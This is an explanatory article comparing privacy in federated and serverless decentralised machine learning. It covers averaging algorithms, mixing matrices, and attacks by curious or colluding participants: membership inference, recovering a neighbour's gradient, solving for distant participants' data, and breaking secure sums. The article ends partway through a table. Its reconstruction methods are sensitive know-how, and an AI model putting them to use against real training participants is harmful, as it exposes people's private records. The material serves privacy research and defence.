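# Decentralised learning without a central server: privacy and malicious participants

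## How training works with and without a server, and why removing it was expected to help privacy

In decentralised learning, several participants, such as hospitals, companies or phones, train one machine-learning model together while each keeps its own data. Each trains on its own records and sends the results directly to other participants, with no central machine to collect or combine them. The method developed alongside federated learning, in which participants also keep their data but send their results to a central server. Part of the appeal of removing the server was the hope that no single party could then read what everyone sends. Whether this improves privacy depends on who receives what at each step of training.

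### Federated averaging

The models are mostly neural networks, which use a long list of numbers, called parameters, to turn an input such as a photograph into an output such as a label. Training changes the parameters in small steps. At each step, the computer uses a batch of examples to calculate the gradient, which is the direction of change in the parameters that would increase the model's error fastest. It then moves the parameters slightly in the opposite direction.

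*Communication-Efficient Learning of Deep Networks from Decentralized Data* (McMahan, Moore and colleagues at Google, 2016) introduced the term federated learning and its standard algorithm, federated averaging. Suppose the participants hold n training examples in total, and participant k holds n_k of them. One round runs as follows.

1. The server picks some participants at random and sends them the current model, w(t).
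2. Each of them takes a number of gradient steps on its own data and ends up with its own version of the model, w_k(t+1).
3. Each sends that version back. This is its model update.
4. The server averages what it has received, giving more weight to participants with more data. If everyone took part, the new model is w(t+1) = Σ_k (n_k / n) · w_k(t+1).

If each participant takes exactly one training step using all its data, averaging the resulting models gives the same result as averaging the gradients, which is one ordinary training step on the pooled data. This is no longer true when participants take many local steps, so McMahan and colleagues tested whether averaging still works. They trained two digit-recognition models on separate sets of 600 images. When the two models started from different random parameters, their average was a bad model. When both started from the same parameters,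 the average had a lower error on the full training set than either model alone. Federated averaging restarts every participant from a common model each round, which let it reach a good model in 10 to 100 times fewer rounds of communication than sending an update after every step.

The modest privacy argument for federated learning was that an update cannot contain more information than the data it was computed from, and usually contains much less. McMahan and colleagues added that "some trust of the server" was still necessary. They called their method "decentralized" because the data stay spread out, but later researchers mostly use that word for training with no server.

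### The same training without a server

Lian, Zhang and colleagues (2017), in *Can Decentralized Algorithms Outperform Centralized Algorithms?*, analysed the algorithm that became the usual reference point, decentralised parallel stochastic gradient descent, or D-PSGD. The participants form a graph, the topology, and two participants with a link between them are neighbours. Everyone starts from the same parameters. In each round, every participant

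1. takes a gradient step on a batch of its own data;
2. sends the resulting model to its neighbours and receives theirs;
3. replaces its model with a weighted average of its own and the ones it has just received.

The 2017 version averages before applying the gradient, but Lian and colleagues note that their analysis still holds if the two steps are swapped. The order given here follows *On the (In)security of Peer-to-Peer Decentralized Machine Learning* (Pasquini, Raynal and Troncoso, 2022), the first detailed study of privacy in this setting.

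A compact way to write the averaging is to stack all the participants' models in a matrix X, one row each. Call it X(t+1/2) after the local gradient step. Then

X(t+1) = W X(t+1/2),

where W is the mixing matrix and its entry W_ij is the weight that participant i gives to participant j's update. For a single participant this reads x_i(t+1) = Σ_j W_ij x_j(t+1/2). If i and j are not neighbours, W_ij is zero.

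Not every W brings the models together. Lian and colleagues require weights between 0 and 1 with every row adding up to 1, so that each participant computes a weighted average and models that already agree stay in agreement. They also require W to be symmetric, so its columns add up to 1 as well (such a matrix is "doubly stochastic") and the averaging step leaves the mean of all the models unchanged. If the columns did not add up to 1, some participants' data would end up counting for more than others'.

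The remaining condition concerns the eigenvalues of W, the factors by which it scales certain patterns of values across the participants. One eigenvalue is always 1 and belongs to the pattern in which all participants have the same value. The others must all be smaller than 1 in absolute value, because each averaging step multiplies disagreement by at most the largest of their absolute values. A graph in two separate pieces fails this condition because nothing passes between the pieces. Two participants who give each other weight 1 and themselves weight 0 also fail it, because they swap models at every step and never reach agreement. The spectral gap is the difference between 1 and the largest absolute value among the other eigenvalues, and denser graphs generally have a wider one.

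Averaging pulls the participants' models together, while gradient steps on different data push them apart. Pasquini and colleagues measure the balance between these effects with the consensus distance, which is the squared difference between two participants' parameters, averaged over all pairs. In federated learning, everybody begins each round from the same model, so the distance is zero at the start of each round. In decentralised learning, it is zero at the common starting point, rises, and approaches zero again as training settles.

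Lian and colleagues wanted to make training faster. They proved that, after enough rounds, D-PSGD improves the model as fast per round as training with a server does, though reaching that point takes more rounds when the spectral gap is narrow. A server has to exchange messages with all n participants every round, whereas a participant in D-PSGD exchanges them only with its neighbours (two on a ring). In tests on slow networks with up to 112 graphics processors, this made D-PSGD up to ten times faster than training with a server.

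### A chain of five participants

Pasquini and colleagues use a small example to show how information travels. Five participants are arranged in a line, and each averages its own model with its neighbours' models, weighting them equally. The two at the ends average two models and the three in the middle average three. Suppose participant 5's local training raises one parameter by 54, nobody else's training changes that parameter, and the group then only averages.

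| Averaging steps | Participant 1 | Participant 2 | Participant 3 | Participant 4 | Participant 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 54 |
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 18 | 27 |
| 2 | 0 | 0 | 6 | 15 | 22.5 |
| 3 | 0 | 2 | 7 | 14.5 | 18.75 |
| 4 | 1 | 3 | 7.8 | 13.4 | 16.6 |
| Long run | 8.3 | 8.3 | 8.3 | 8.3 | 8.3 |

Participant 5's update first reaches participant 1 at the fourth step, with a weight of 1/54, or a little under 2%. Participants 4, 3 and 2 each average three models, so each multiplies the update's weight by 1/3, and participant 1 then multiplies it by 1/2 because it averages only two. Under federated averaging with equal amounts of data, participant 5's update would have had a weight of 1/5 in everyone's model after one round. When Pasquini and colleagues trained a real model on this chain, participant 1's model did worse on another participant's training data the further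 away that participant was.

The bottom row shows why W should be symmetric. The fair average of 54 over five participants is 10.8, but the chain settles at 8.3 because equal weighting gives the end participants less influence than those in the middle. This matrix breaks the condition that Lian and colleagues set. The condition holds if every link has weight 1/3 and the two end participants keep 2/3 for their own models. The chain then settles at 10.8, and participant 5's weight in participant 1's model after four steps drops to 1/81.

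Participant 4 is the interesting one for privacy, because participant 5 sent it the full 54 before any averaging took place. An update weakens with distance from its sender, but the sender's neighbours receive it in full.

### Adversaries, attacks and one defence

A passive adversary follows the protocol but tries to infer other people's data from the messages it receives. In federated learning, the adversary may be the server operator or a participant. In decentralised learning, it can be any participant. Nobody can detect such an adversary by watching the messages, because it sends exactly what an honest participant would send.

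A Byzantine participant may send anything, whether through malice or a fault. The term comes from distributed computing research, and the survey *Advances and Open Problems in Federated Learning* (Avent, Kairouz and colleagues, 2019) uses it for clients that send arbitrary values in place of honest updates. A plain average has no defence against them. If three honest participants send 1, 2 and 3, a fourth can make the average 100 by sending 394.

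Membership inference is an attack that tries to determine whether a given record was in a model's training data. If the model was built from the records of people with one illness, knowing that someone's record was used reveals their diagnosis. The attack works because models tend to make smaller errors and give more confident answers on their training examples than on new ones. In the very simple version that Pasquini and colleagues use, the attacker computes a score from the model's output and the correct label, and guesses "member" when the score falls below a threshold. They test on equal numbers of members and non-members, so random guessing is right half the time. An attacker learns more from a model that is skewed towards one person's data than from one that reflects everybody's equally, so it matters whether the attacker has an individual update or an average.

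Gradient inversion goes further and reconstructs the training examples. A gradient is computed from the examples by a fixed formula, which can sometimes be inverted. Suppose the first layer multiplies the input by weights and then adds a constant, the bias. For a single example x, the gradient for one unit's weights is d·x and the gradient for its bias is d, so dividing the first by the second gives x exactly. Division is less exact for batches of many examples, so attackers search instead. They start from noise, compute the gradient it would produce, and adjust the noise until that gradient matches the participant's. They need both the participant's gradient and the parameters the participant used to compute it. McMahan and colleagues had already noticed a simple case, where a model has one input per word and the parameters with nonzero gradients show which words a person has typed.

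Secure aggregation is a cryptographic protocol that lets the receiver learn only the sum of several updates. *Secure Aggregation Is Not All You Need* (Gilbert, 2022) explains that participants add large masks to their updates, chosen so that the masks cancel in the total. For example, if three participants have the updates 5, 8 and 2, the first and second might secretly agree on the number 40, the first and third on 13, and the second and third on 27. In each pair, one adds the number and the other subtracts it. The first sends 5 + 40 + 13 = 58, the second 8 − 40 + 27 = −5, and the third 2 − 13 − 27 = −38. These messages add up to 15, the same as the original updates. Real protocols draw the masks from a huge range, with arithmetic that wraps around, so that a masked value on its own carries no information. Masking doesn't affect training, because averaging needs only the sum. However, the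 receiver still gets that sum every round, and Gilbert's thesis is largely about servers that cheat the protocol by inventing participants.

### The case against the server

In basic federated learning, the server's operator can read every participant's update in every round. The operator also chose the parameters the participants started from, and so has both pieces of information needed for gradient inversion. Secure aggregation hides the individual updates from the operator, provided it follows the protocol honestly.

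The operator also controls what the server sends back, since the basic protocol doesn't require it to send everyone the same model, or the model that the averaging produced. Avent and colleagues note that a malicious server can tamper with the training and that it also selects the participants. It could favour devices that an attacker already controls, or fill a round with fake devices and include only one real person.

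Participants also depend on the server. *Federated Learning for Healthcare Informatics* (2019), a survey, objects that all participants have to agree on one trusted central body, and that training stops for everyone if it fails. *BrainTorrent* (Guha Roy, Siddiqui and colleagues, 2019) contrasts hospitals with the phone users for whom Google designed its method. A server is convenient for millions of phones on slow connections, but a medical community has perhaps a few dozen centres with good networks, and may find no outside body that all of them would trust.

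Some current reasons for removing the server have little to do with privacy. *Practical Federated Learning without a Server* (Dhasade, Pouwelse and colleagues, 2025) is motivated by missing hardware, weak infrastructure and running costs. In experiments with up to 1,000 participants, its system, Plexus, cut communication by a factor of 15.8 to 292 compared with conventional decentralised algorithms.

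### Where the privacy claim came from

The idea that decentralised computation protects data is older than federated learning. Lian and colleagues mention that control theorists had used decentralised algorithms to protect data. In machine learning, the idea spread through work in medicine.

Guha Roy and colleagues presented BrainTorrent in May 2019 as the first serverless, peer-to-peer form of federated learning. At each step, one hospital, picked at random, asks all the others whether they have a newer model. Any hospital that has one sends its parameters, and the first hospital merges these with its own and trains the result on its own data. The researchers tested the method on marking out brain structures in MRI scans. With 20 training scans spread over five simulated hospitals, the merged model scored 0.863 on a measure of overlap with expert markings, where 1 is perfect. Federated averaging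 with a server scored 0.845, and a model with access to all the scans scored 0.866.

These are good results on accuracy. On privacy, Guha Roy and colleagues state that "the sharing of models does not compromise patient privacy", but they ran no attack to test this. Their procedure gives some reason to doubt it, because the hospital whose turn it is receives the others' individual models, just as a server would have. Each hospital now has to trust all the others instead of a single outsider.

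Avent and colleagues, whose survey grew out of a workshop at Google in June 2019, listed privacy among the open problems of fully decentralised learning. They described the task as preventing any client from reconstructing another client's data from its shared updates. Participants could add random noise to their own updates, but this often makes the model much worse. Secure aggregation and related methods reduce that loss of quality when there is a server, but they "do not easily integrate" with decentralised algorithms. They also raised the possibility that the spreading of information through a network might itself strengthen the protection that noise gives. They noted that somebody still has to choose the model, the algorithm and the settings, so removing the server does not remove every central role.

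Warnat-Herresthal, Schultze and colleagues made the most prominent version of the claim in *Swarm Learning for decentralized and confidential clinical machine learning* (*Nature*, May 2021). They argued that federated learning leaves the parameters with central custodians, "which concentrates power". Swarm learning uses a blockchain, a ledger that the members keep jointly, to admit new members and elect one member to merge the parameters. They tested it on more than 95,000 chest X-rays and the gene-activity profiles of more than 16,400 blood samples, with the aim of detecting leukaemia, tuberculosis, COVID-19 and lung disease. Swarm learning produced better models than single sites could train alone. They also wrote that the method fulfils local confidentiality rules "by design".

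That claim is reasonable for raw records, which never leave the hospital. But the evidence from the four medical cases is about diagnostic accuracy and shows little about what the exchanged parameters reveal. Swarm learning also still has a server, according to *Federated Analysis for Privacy-Preserving Data Sharing*, a technical and legal primer, but the members elect it from among themselves and change it during training. This addresses the concern about concentrated power fairly well. It does less for confidentiality, because over a long run the members take turns as the server, and whichever member holds that role can read the updates.

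Others made the claim outside medicine. *Papaya* (2023), a proposal for peer-to-peer training, starts from the premise that combining updates on a central server "at once compromises security and privacy", and presents removing the server as the solution. Pasquini and colleagues reviewed this literature and found that papers either asserted a privacy advantage without evidence or gave no privacy argument at all. From their own attacks, they concluded that decentralised learning exposes participants more than training with a server does.

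### Two choices behind every comparison

The early optimism had a sound basis, since distant participants in the graph receive only diluted mixtures and no single party has to receive everything. But as the chain of five shows, federated learning keeps participants from seeing one another's individual updates, while the plain decentralised algorithm sends those updates to neighbours. Whether removing the server is worthwhile depends on whether the participants trust it and whether secure aggregation hides the updates.

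| Who is looking | Updates sent openly | Updates under secure aggregation |
|---|---|---|
| Server operator, federated | Every participant's update, one by one | The sum for the round |
| Another participant, federated | The averaged model | The averaged model |
| A neighbour, decentralised | Each neighbour's update, one by one | The sum over its neighbours |
| A participant further away, decentralised | Mixtures | Mixtures |

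If the participants trust the server, the only remaining privacy risk comes from other participants. Removing the server does not reduce that risk, because participants learn less about each other's updates in federated learning than in decentralised learning. If they do not trust the server and send it their updates in readable form, removing it replaces one observer who reads everybody's updates with a few neighbours who each read only some of them. That may well suit someone who knows their neighbours and distrusts the operator, but perhaps not someone joining a network of strangers.

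Secure aggregation changes the comparison again. Avent and colleagues report that a round of training across phones usually involves 50 to 5,000 devices, so if everyone follows the protocol, the operator sees only a sum of at least dozens of updates. On a sparse graph, a neighbour sees a sum of two or three. Participant 1 in the chain has only one neighbour, so the sum it receives is that neighbour's update.

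## What a curious participant can learn from its neighbours

Under the plain decentralised algorithm, participants receive each neighbour's update individually and in readable form every round. A passive adversary only has to store these updates and do some arithmetic on them. Pasquini and colleagues compared what such an attacker can learn with what a participant or the server can learn in federated learning. Their attacker knows its own neighbours but not the rest of the topology. Later researchers assumed an attacker that knows the whole graph or has a few accomplices, and some of their attacks worked against participants that never exchange messages with the attacker.

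### Local generalisation and system knowledge

Pasquini and colleagues trace the leakage to two properties of decentralised training, which they call local generalisation and system knowledge.

Local generalisation means that a participant's model mostly reflects its own data and the data of those nearest to it, as in the chain of five participants. Until the models agree, an update therefore reveals more about its sender's records than about anyone else's, which makes membership inference easier.

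System knowledge means that a participant receives several separate updates per round, each mixing the data of a different part of the graph, whereas a federated participant receives a single average. By comparing the separate updates, a participant can estimate what one neighbour added.

Adding links to the graph reduces local generalisation, because each average includes more participants and everyone is closer together in the graph. But each link to the attacker also gives it one more separate update. On a ring of 36 participants, an attacker receives 2 of the other 35 updates each round, and its neighbours' models are heavily biased towards their owners' data. On a complete graph of the same size, where every participant is linked to every other, all the models are equal after each round of averaging, as in federated learning, but the attacker receives all 35 updates individually, as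 a federated server would.

### Membership inference on a neighbour's model

To measure the effect of local generalisation, Pasquini and colleagues trained ResNet20, a fairly small image-recognition network, on three collections of labelled photographs (CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and STL10). They divided the photographs among the participants at random and in equal shares, so nobody's data was unusual. They used three kinds of topology:

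- a torus of 36 participants, which is a grid whose edges wrap around so that everyone has four neighbours;
- random graphs of 36 participants in which everyone has the same number of neighbours (3, 6, 12 or 24);
- a social network of 32 people with 5.74 neighbours on average.

The baseline for comparison was federated averaging, with every participant taking part in every round and training on one batch. Each experiment was repeated 16 times with a randomly chosen attacker.

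The attacker treats each update it receives as a finished model and runs the simple membership test on it. A federated participant can run the test only on the global model. Because the two methods learn at different speeds, Pasquini and colleagues compared them at points where they had the same generalisation error, the gap between a model's accuracy on its training data and on new data. A large gap is a sign that the model has memorised its examples.

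Early in decentralised training, the consensus distance was large and updates leaked membership even though the generalisation error was close to zero. At that stage, a federated participant could do little better than guess membership. As the consensus distance approached zero towards the end of training, leakage became about equal in the two settings because a neighbour's update was by then almost the same as everyone else's.

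Leakage fell as the number of neighbours rose from 3 to 24. It grew on a torus of 64 participants, who still have four neighbours each but are further apart on average. A growing network therefore needs more links per participant to keep the risk constant. Leakage also rose when participants took two or three local training steps per round instead of one. A smaller model with 225,000 parameters leaked less but followed the same pattern, as did a model that classified film reviews.

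### Subtracting the other neighbours

The received update still contains other people's contributions. Pasquini and colleagues try to remove them with what they call functional marginalisation. Suppose the attacker holds m models, counting its own, and S is the sum of all of them except the victim's. The attacker then computes

m · x_v − S,

where x_v is the victim's update. If x_v were the average of the victim's own contribution and the other m − 1 models, this would return the contribution exactly. In practice it is an approximation, because the victim has averaged with its own neighbours rather than the attacker's.

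The formula exaggerates differences between the victim's model and the others. On a torus, an attacker has four neighbours, so it holds five models including its own. Suppose one parameter is 10 in the victim's model and 7, 8, 8 and 9 in the others, which average 8. The formula gives 5 × 10 − 32 = 18, where 32 is the sum of the other four values. The victim's value is 2 above the others' average, but the result is 10 above it.

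Subtraction helps the attacker only when the consensus distance is small but not zero. It then isolates the victim's part well, and membership inference improves sharply. When the distance is large, the other models are a poor guide to what the victim mixed in, and the attacker does better with the original update. At full consensus nothing is left to isolate, and the formula returns the model unchanged. An attacker can estimate the consensus distance from the updates it receives and pick the better method each round. Both methods need messages from just one round, so they also work on graphs in which participants keep changing neighbours.

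### Recovering a neighbour's gradient

A federated server has both the gradient and the starting parameters that gradient inversion needs. A neighbour receives only the result of the training step,

x_v(t+1/2) = x_v(t) − η g,

where g is the gradient and η, the learning rate, sets the size of the step. To find g, the attacker has to know x_v(t), the model from which the victim started the round. Pasquini and colleagues identify three situations in which it does:

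- In the first round, if everyone starts from the same parameters.
- At consensus, when the victim's model is the same as the attacker's own.
- At any time, if the attacker has links to all of the victim's neighbours.

Participants could avoid the first-round problem by starting from different parameters, though this may harm training. Consensus is harder to avoid because the averaging is meant to produce it. But the models never quite match while participants are still training on different data, and the attacker's own model is a good substitute for the victim's only if the two differ by much less than one training step.

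In the last situation, the attacker uses system knowledge to work out the victim's gradient. The victim starts from the average of the updates that it and its neighbours sent in the previous round, and the attacker has seen all of these. Suppose the victim, the attacker and one other neighbour sent 6, 9 and 3 for some parameter. The victim then starts from 6. If it next sends 5.8 and the learning rate is 0.1, the attacker can calculate the gradient as (6 − 5.8) / 0.1 = 2.

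An attacker who doesn't know the victim's neighbours can try different subsets of last round's updates and keep the one whose average is closest to the victim's new update. This works because a training step changes the model only a little. The attacker needs a link to the victim for just two consecutive rounds. Pasquini and colleagues used this method to recover gradients from batches of 16 CIFAR-10 photographs, then reconstructed recognisable pictures from them. The reconstructions were as good as a federated server could get from the same batches.

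How often the condition holds depends on the graph. On a six-by-six torus, no two neighbours have a neighbour in common, so a participant who keeps to its four links can never meet the condition. Pasquini and colleagues reply that decentralised protocols generally let participants choose their neighbours, so an attacker can connect to everyone. That is a danger in an open network, but much less of one among ten hospitals that have agreed on a fixed graph.

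They conclude that no topology protects participants from a curious participant as well as federated learning does. A federated system has at most one powerful observer, the server, whereas a decentralised one may have as many as it has well-connected members. Their case is strong for leakage to other participants, because they measured it on sparse graphs, and on a complete graph anyone can read the individual updates. The comparison with the server is more conditional, because a passive participant can learn as much as a server only if it has enough links. It is unclear from these experiments whether someone mainly worried about the server would be better or worse off with a few curious neighbours.

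### Solving for participants further away

These attacks all target direct neighbours, but more distant participants can also be exposed. Other participants mix their updates many times before the attacker receives anything. In *Privacy Attacks in Decentralized Learning*, El Mrini, Cyffers and Bellet (2024) showed that an attacker who knows the graph and the mixing matrix can often undo this mixing.

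They begin with gossip averaging, in which participants repeatedly average a private number with their neighbours' and do no training. Each message is then a weighted sum of the original numbers, with known weights. In the chain of five, for example, the symmetric weights are 1/3 on every link, and each end gives its own number a weight of 2/3. The private numbers are x1 to x5. Participant 1 is the attacker and receives messages only from participant 2.

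| Averaging steps so far | What participant 2 sends | What participant 1 can now work out |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | x2 | x2 |
| 1 | (x1 + x2 + x3) / 3 | x3 |
| 2 | (3x1 + 3x2 + 2x3 + x4) / 9 | x4 |
| 3 | (9x1 + 8x2 + 6x3 + 3x4 + x5) / 27 | x5 |

After four messages from a single neighbour, participant 1 knows everyone's number. Participant 5's number, x5, has a weight of only 1/27 in the last message, but participant 1 knows every other term in the sum and can solve for it. Distance makes the attack more sensitive to errors, because solving for x5 multiplies any error in the last message by 27.

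The general version stacks these equations into one system, K X = Y. X lists the unknown private numbers, and Y lists everything the attackers have received, together with their own numbers. Each row of K holds the weights for one message. For the message neighbour v sends after t steps, that is row v of W^t, the t-th power of the mixing matrix. The attackers simplify the system by standard elimination. Each row that ends up with a single 1 and zeros elsewhere gives them one person's number. The remaining rows give relations between numbers that the attackers cannot separate.

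Some numbers stay hidden. If two participants are each linked only to the same third person, and their weights are equal, an attacker elsewhere in the graph learns only the sum of their numbers. It is hard to tell from a drawing of the graph who will be safe. El Mrini and colleagues give a small example in which adding one participant to a group of four exposes everybody, and a similar one in which an extra participant hides more people. But whom a given attacker could expose depends only on the graph and the weights, so the organisers of a training run can calculate it in advance.

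Training makes the problem harder because gradients change every round, which adds new unknowns faster than new equations. El Mrini and colleagues assume that each participant's gradient is a fixed part plus random variation. The attackers first subtract the effect of their own updates. The fixed parts then enter neighbour v's message in round t with weights from row v of I + V + V² + … + V^t, where V is the part of W that covers everyone except the attackers. Least squares, a standard method for fitting noisy equations, estimates each person's gradient, and gradient inversion reconstructs training data from these estimates.

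| Graph | What participants did | Attackers | Whose data they recovered |
|---|---|---|---|
| Example with 12 participants | Averaging | 2 | 8 of the other 10, after three rounds |
| Random graphs of 20 to 100 participants with about 3 to 6 neighbours each | Averaging | 1 to 3 | Many people beyond their neighbours, and a larger share with more links or more attackers |
| 148 Facebook users with a friend in common | Averaging | 1 | Usually most of the attacker's own cluster of friends, and some people outside it |
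| 15 Florentine families linked by marriage | Training | 1 | A large share, unless the attacker was at the edge of the graph |
| Line of 31 participants | Training | 1, at one end | People up to 28 steps away with a simple model on CIFAR-10, and up to 26 with a small neural network on handwritten digits |

For averaging, the attacker's number of neighbours was the best predictor of how many people it could expose, with a rank correlation of 0.94 on both random and Facebook graphs. One neighbour can be enough to expose others, though, when participants are connected in a line.

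The training results were obtained under conditions that favoured the attacker. Each participant had only one record, so the attacker did not have to separate the records in a batch. The attack started when the model was close to its final state and gradients had become stable. The learning rates were very low, between 0.0001 and 0.000001, and the reconstructions failed at higher ones. Pasquini and colleagues started training at 0.1, although their schedule would lower the rate to 0.0001 after 450 rounds. The Florentine test also used a fairly low standard for counting a picture as recovered, allowing a typical pixel error of almost a third of the full brightness range. The evidence for the attack on averaging is therefore solid, but the results on training mainly show a risk in its late stages and are less useful for judging everyday risk.

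The attackers also need to know W. El Mrini and colleagues defend this assumption by arguing that collaborations between hospitals are usually public, and that participants know at least their own weights, so several of them may infer much of the rest by pooling what they know.

### How mixing changes the leakage

If leakage comes from models that are biased towards their owners' data, faster mixing should reduce it. Touat, Nicolas and colleagues (2024) tested this in *Exposing the Vulnerability of Decentralized Learning to Membership Inference Attacks*, using 150 participants (60 for CIFAR-100). They were responding to a dispute between Pasquini and colleagues' work and an information-theoretic study that had found federated learning less private than decentralised learning. Both had mainly studied fixed graphs.

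They compared two merging rules. In ordinary gossip learning, each participant wakes up at its own times and sends its model to one random neighbour, who averages it with their own and trains straight away. In "send-all-merge-once", the receiver stores incoming models until it next wakes up, then averages all of them with its own, trains once and sends the result to all its neighbours.

They also compared fixed neighbours with changing ones. In the changing version, a participant who wakes up begins by swapping places in the graph with a random neighbour.

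The attack was again a threshold test, run on every participant's model. Touat and colleagues set the threshold using the victim's own training data, which no real attacker would have, so the results are an upper limit for this kind of test. The ranges below cover the results on four datasets: CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100, pictures of clothing and shopping records. The last column gives the share of training records that the attacker identifies while wrongly flagging at most 1% of other records.

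| Setting | Best model accuracy | Attack accuracy (guessing = 50%) | Training records identified |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 neighbours, ordinary merging | 29.9–82.6% | 63.5–94.1% | 3.68–15.7% |
| 5 neighbours, send-all-merge-once | 35.4–88.4% | 62.7–92.9% | 3.66–16.1% |
| 2 neighbours, fixed | 15.8–76.4% | 72.0–98.8% | 2.0–91.8% |
| 2 neighbours, changing | 30.4–80.9% | 67.0–94.6% | 2.0–20.3% |

The merging rule improved the models by five or six percentage points, but it requires more messages and barely changed the leakage. Changing neighbours reduced leakage much more. With two fixed neighbours, the attacker could identify 91.8% of the training records in the worst case, compared with 20.3% when neighbours changed.

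On CIFAR-10, raising the number of neighbours from 2 to 25 also improved the models and reduced the leakage. Using ten changing neighbours worked about as well as using 25 fixed ones and required sending 40% as many models.

A sparse fixed graph does so badly because W has an eigenvalue just below 1. On a ring of 150 participants with equal weights, the largest eigenvalue below 1 is about 0.9994, so the slowest pattern of disagreement shrinks by only 0.06% per averaging step, or about 14% over 250 steps, the number of rounds in most of these experiments. If the graph changes between steps, participants who were far apart soon become neighbours. In simulations of averaging alone, Touat and colleagues found that disagreement shrank much faster when the graph changed.

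Mixing did not prevent all leakage. When the researchers split the shopping records very unevenly, so that participants held records from different types of customer, the best accuracy fell from 77.4% to 52.4% and leakage rose in every round. Changing neighbours helped but did not close the gap. Models that overfitted early also kept leaking after their generalisation error had improved, so a model's current error is an incomplete guide to the risk. The researchers also planted records with deliberately wrong labels, which models tend to memorise. The attack found up to 100% of these, and changing neighbours reduced this share substantially only for the shopping records.

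The study has no federated comparison, so it shows how to make decentralised learning leak less, not whether it leaks less than training with a server. Its observer also sees every model in the network, so the study misses a cost of changing neighbours. Over hundreds of rounds, a participant whose neighbours keep changing may expose its individual updates to much of the network, rather than to only two fixed neighbours. El Mrini and colleagues note that their attack still works on a changing graph if the attackers know the averaging weights used in each round, and that it may reach more participants. They also found that taking several averaging steps per training step, which would improve mixing, makes their attack easier. Faster mixing therefore protects against an attacker who tests models as they arrive, but not necessarily against one who stores every message and knows the averaging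 weights.

Some theoretical work supports changing neighbours when participants also add noise. *Dropout-Robust Mechanisms for Differentially Private and Fully Decentralized Mean Estimation* (2025) gives conditions under which a limited amount of noise hides individual values during averaging. These conditions cannot hold if the adversary sees every message from two honest participants and nobody ever changes neighbours.

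### Attackers who receive only sums

Participants can stop sending readable updates, so that each learns only the weighted sum of its neighbours' updates. Cooperating attackers can still sometimes recover an individual update, because participants in different positions receive different sums. For example, if three attackers learn p + q, q + r and p + r, where p, q and r are other participants' updates, they can add the first and third sums, subtract the second and halve the result to get p.

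*Topology-Based Reconstruction Prevention for Decentralised Learning* (Dekker, Erkin and Conti, 2023) examined how often repeated secure sums reveal participants' private values. In random networks, three passive adversaries with 15 neighbours found at least one neighbour's private value 11.0% of the time, and needed an average of 8.8 rounds per adversary.

If the attackers know the weights, separating the sums into individual models is ordinary algebra. A good secure aggregation protocol hides the weights too, but *When Topology Betrays Privacy* (Yu, Ji and colleagues, presented November 2026) describes an attack that works without knowing them. The attackers first subtract their own contributions from each sum. An attacker with only one honest neighbour then has that neighbour's model. Otherwise, the attackers have several sums in which both the weights and the models are unknown.

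The attackers can make progress because the weights are simple fractions such as 1/5, which become small whole numbers when multiplied by a common denominator. The same few weights also apply to all of the model's many parameters, so the attackers look for small whole numbers that fit every parameter at once. Cryptographers call this the hidden subset sum problem and have long approached it with lattice reduction, a family of algorithms for finding short vectors in a regular grid of points. Once the attackers have the weights, they solve for the individual models. Yu and colleagues tested the method on images, tables and text, and used the recovered updates to reconstruct training data.

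The attack needs at least as many cooperating attackers as there are honest participants to separate, which is a lot in a dense network but may be only two or three in a sparse one. It yields exact updates only in the first round, when everyone starts from the same known parameters. After that, the attackers can still recover each participant's locally trained model, but not the starting parameters they need to isolate the gradient. On a complete graph with equal weights, all the attackers receive the same sum, so adding attackers gives them no new equations.

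## Studies that find less leakage without a server

Pasquini and colleagues concluded that a curious participant can learn more in decentralised learning than in federated learning, and sometimes as much as a server can. Two studies from 2024 were more favourable to decentralised learning. They measured how much information the messages contain, regardless of the attack used, and then tested the result with attacks. Much of the disagreement arises because both studies compare decentralised learning with a server that reads everyone's gradients.

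### Leakage in bits

Both studies use mutual information, which measures how much one quantity reveals about another:

I(X; Y) = H(X) − H(X | Y).

The entropy H(X) is the uncertainty about X in bits, and H(X | Y) is the uncertainty that remains once Y is known. A fair coin toss has an entropy of one bit. Someone who sees the coin learns the whole bit, but someone told only how many of ten coins, including that one, came up heads learns a small fraction of it. No attack can extract more information from a message than the message contains.

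Ji, Heusdens and colleagues (2024), in *Re-evaluating Privacy in Centralized and Decentralized Learning*, compared federated and decentralised learning, each with and without secure aggregation. Their participants send gradients to their neighbours instead of updated models. The analysis treats the gradients as independent draws from the same Gaussian (bell-shaped) distribution. One participant is a passive adversary, and the researchers calculate what it learns about everyone else's gradient, averaged over all pairs of participants. With a server and open updates, the adversary is whoever reads what the server receives. From most to least leakage, the order is:

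1. a server that receives open updates;
2. decentralised learning with open updates;
3. decentralised learning with secure aggregation;
4. a server with secure aggregation.

On a complete graph with equal weights, removing the server does not change the leakage. On any sparser graph, removing it reduces the average leakage if participants send their updates openly, and increases it under secure aggregation. Ji and colleagues describe secure aggregation with a server as an ideal case that requires the server to be trustworthy, and conclude that decentralised learning generally protects people better where no fully trusted server exists. Their description understates the protection secure aggregation offers, because its purpose is to protect participants from a server they don't fully trust.

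### Ten people on a ring

In a ring of ten participants, each has two neighbours. Of the 10 × 9 = 90 ways to pick an observer and a target, 20 pick neighbours, so the density of the graph is 20/90, or 22%. Without secure aggregation, participants learn their neighbours' full gradients and nothing about the other seven people's. The average leakage is therefore 22% of what a server would receive, although two people still receive each participant's full gradient.

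With secure aggregation, participants receive the average of three gradients, one of them their own. After subtracting that one, they have the sum of two unknown gradients. The information that a sum of independent Gaussians gives about one of its terms is

½ log₂(variance of the sum / variance of the sum without that term).

For two terms, this is ½ log₂(2/1) = 0.5 bits per coordinate (each number in the gradient). In federated learning with secure aggregation, a participant can subtract their own gradient from the total, which leaves the sum of nine others, and learn ½ log₂(9/8) = 0.085 bits per coordinate about each.

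The formulas in the proof by Ji and colleagues have an extra factor of 2πe inside the logarithm. A Gaussian with variance σ² has an entropy of ½ log₂(2πeσ²), and mutual information is the difference between two such entropies, so the factor should cancel. With the factor left in, the server's total would reveal 2.13 bits instead of 0.085, and people would learn roughly 2.05 bits about someone even if they had received no part of that person's gradient. Removing the factor doesn't change the ordering, because it raises both sides of the inequality by the same amount.

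The 22% figure also needs some care. A continuous number has endless decimal places, so someone who receives it exactly learns infinitely many bits, and 22% of infinity is still infinity. The comparison makes sense only for numbers of limited precision, like those that computers store. A Gaussian value with a variance of 1 has about 12 bits of entropy when rounded to three decimal places, which gives these figures in bits per coordinate:

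| Set-up | About a neighbour on the ring | About each of the other seven | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Server, open updates | 12 | 12 | 12 |
| Ring, open updates | 12 | 0 | 2.7 |
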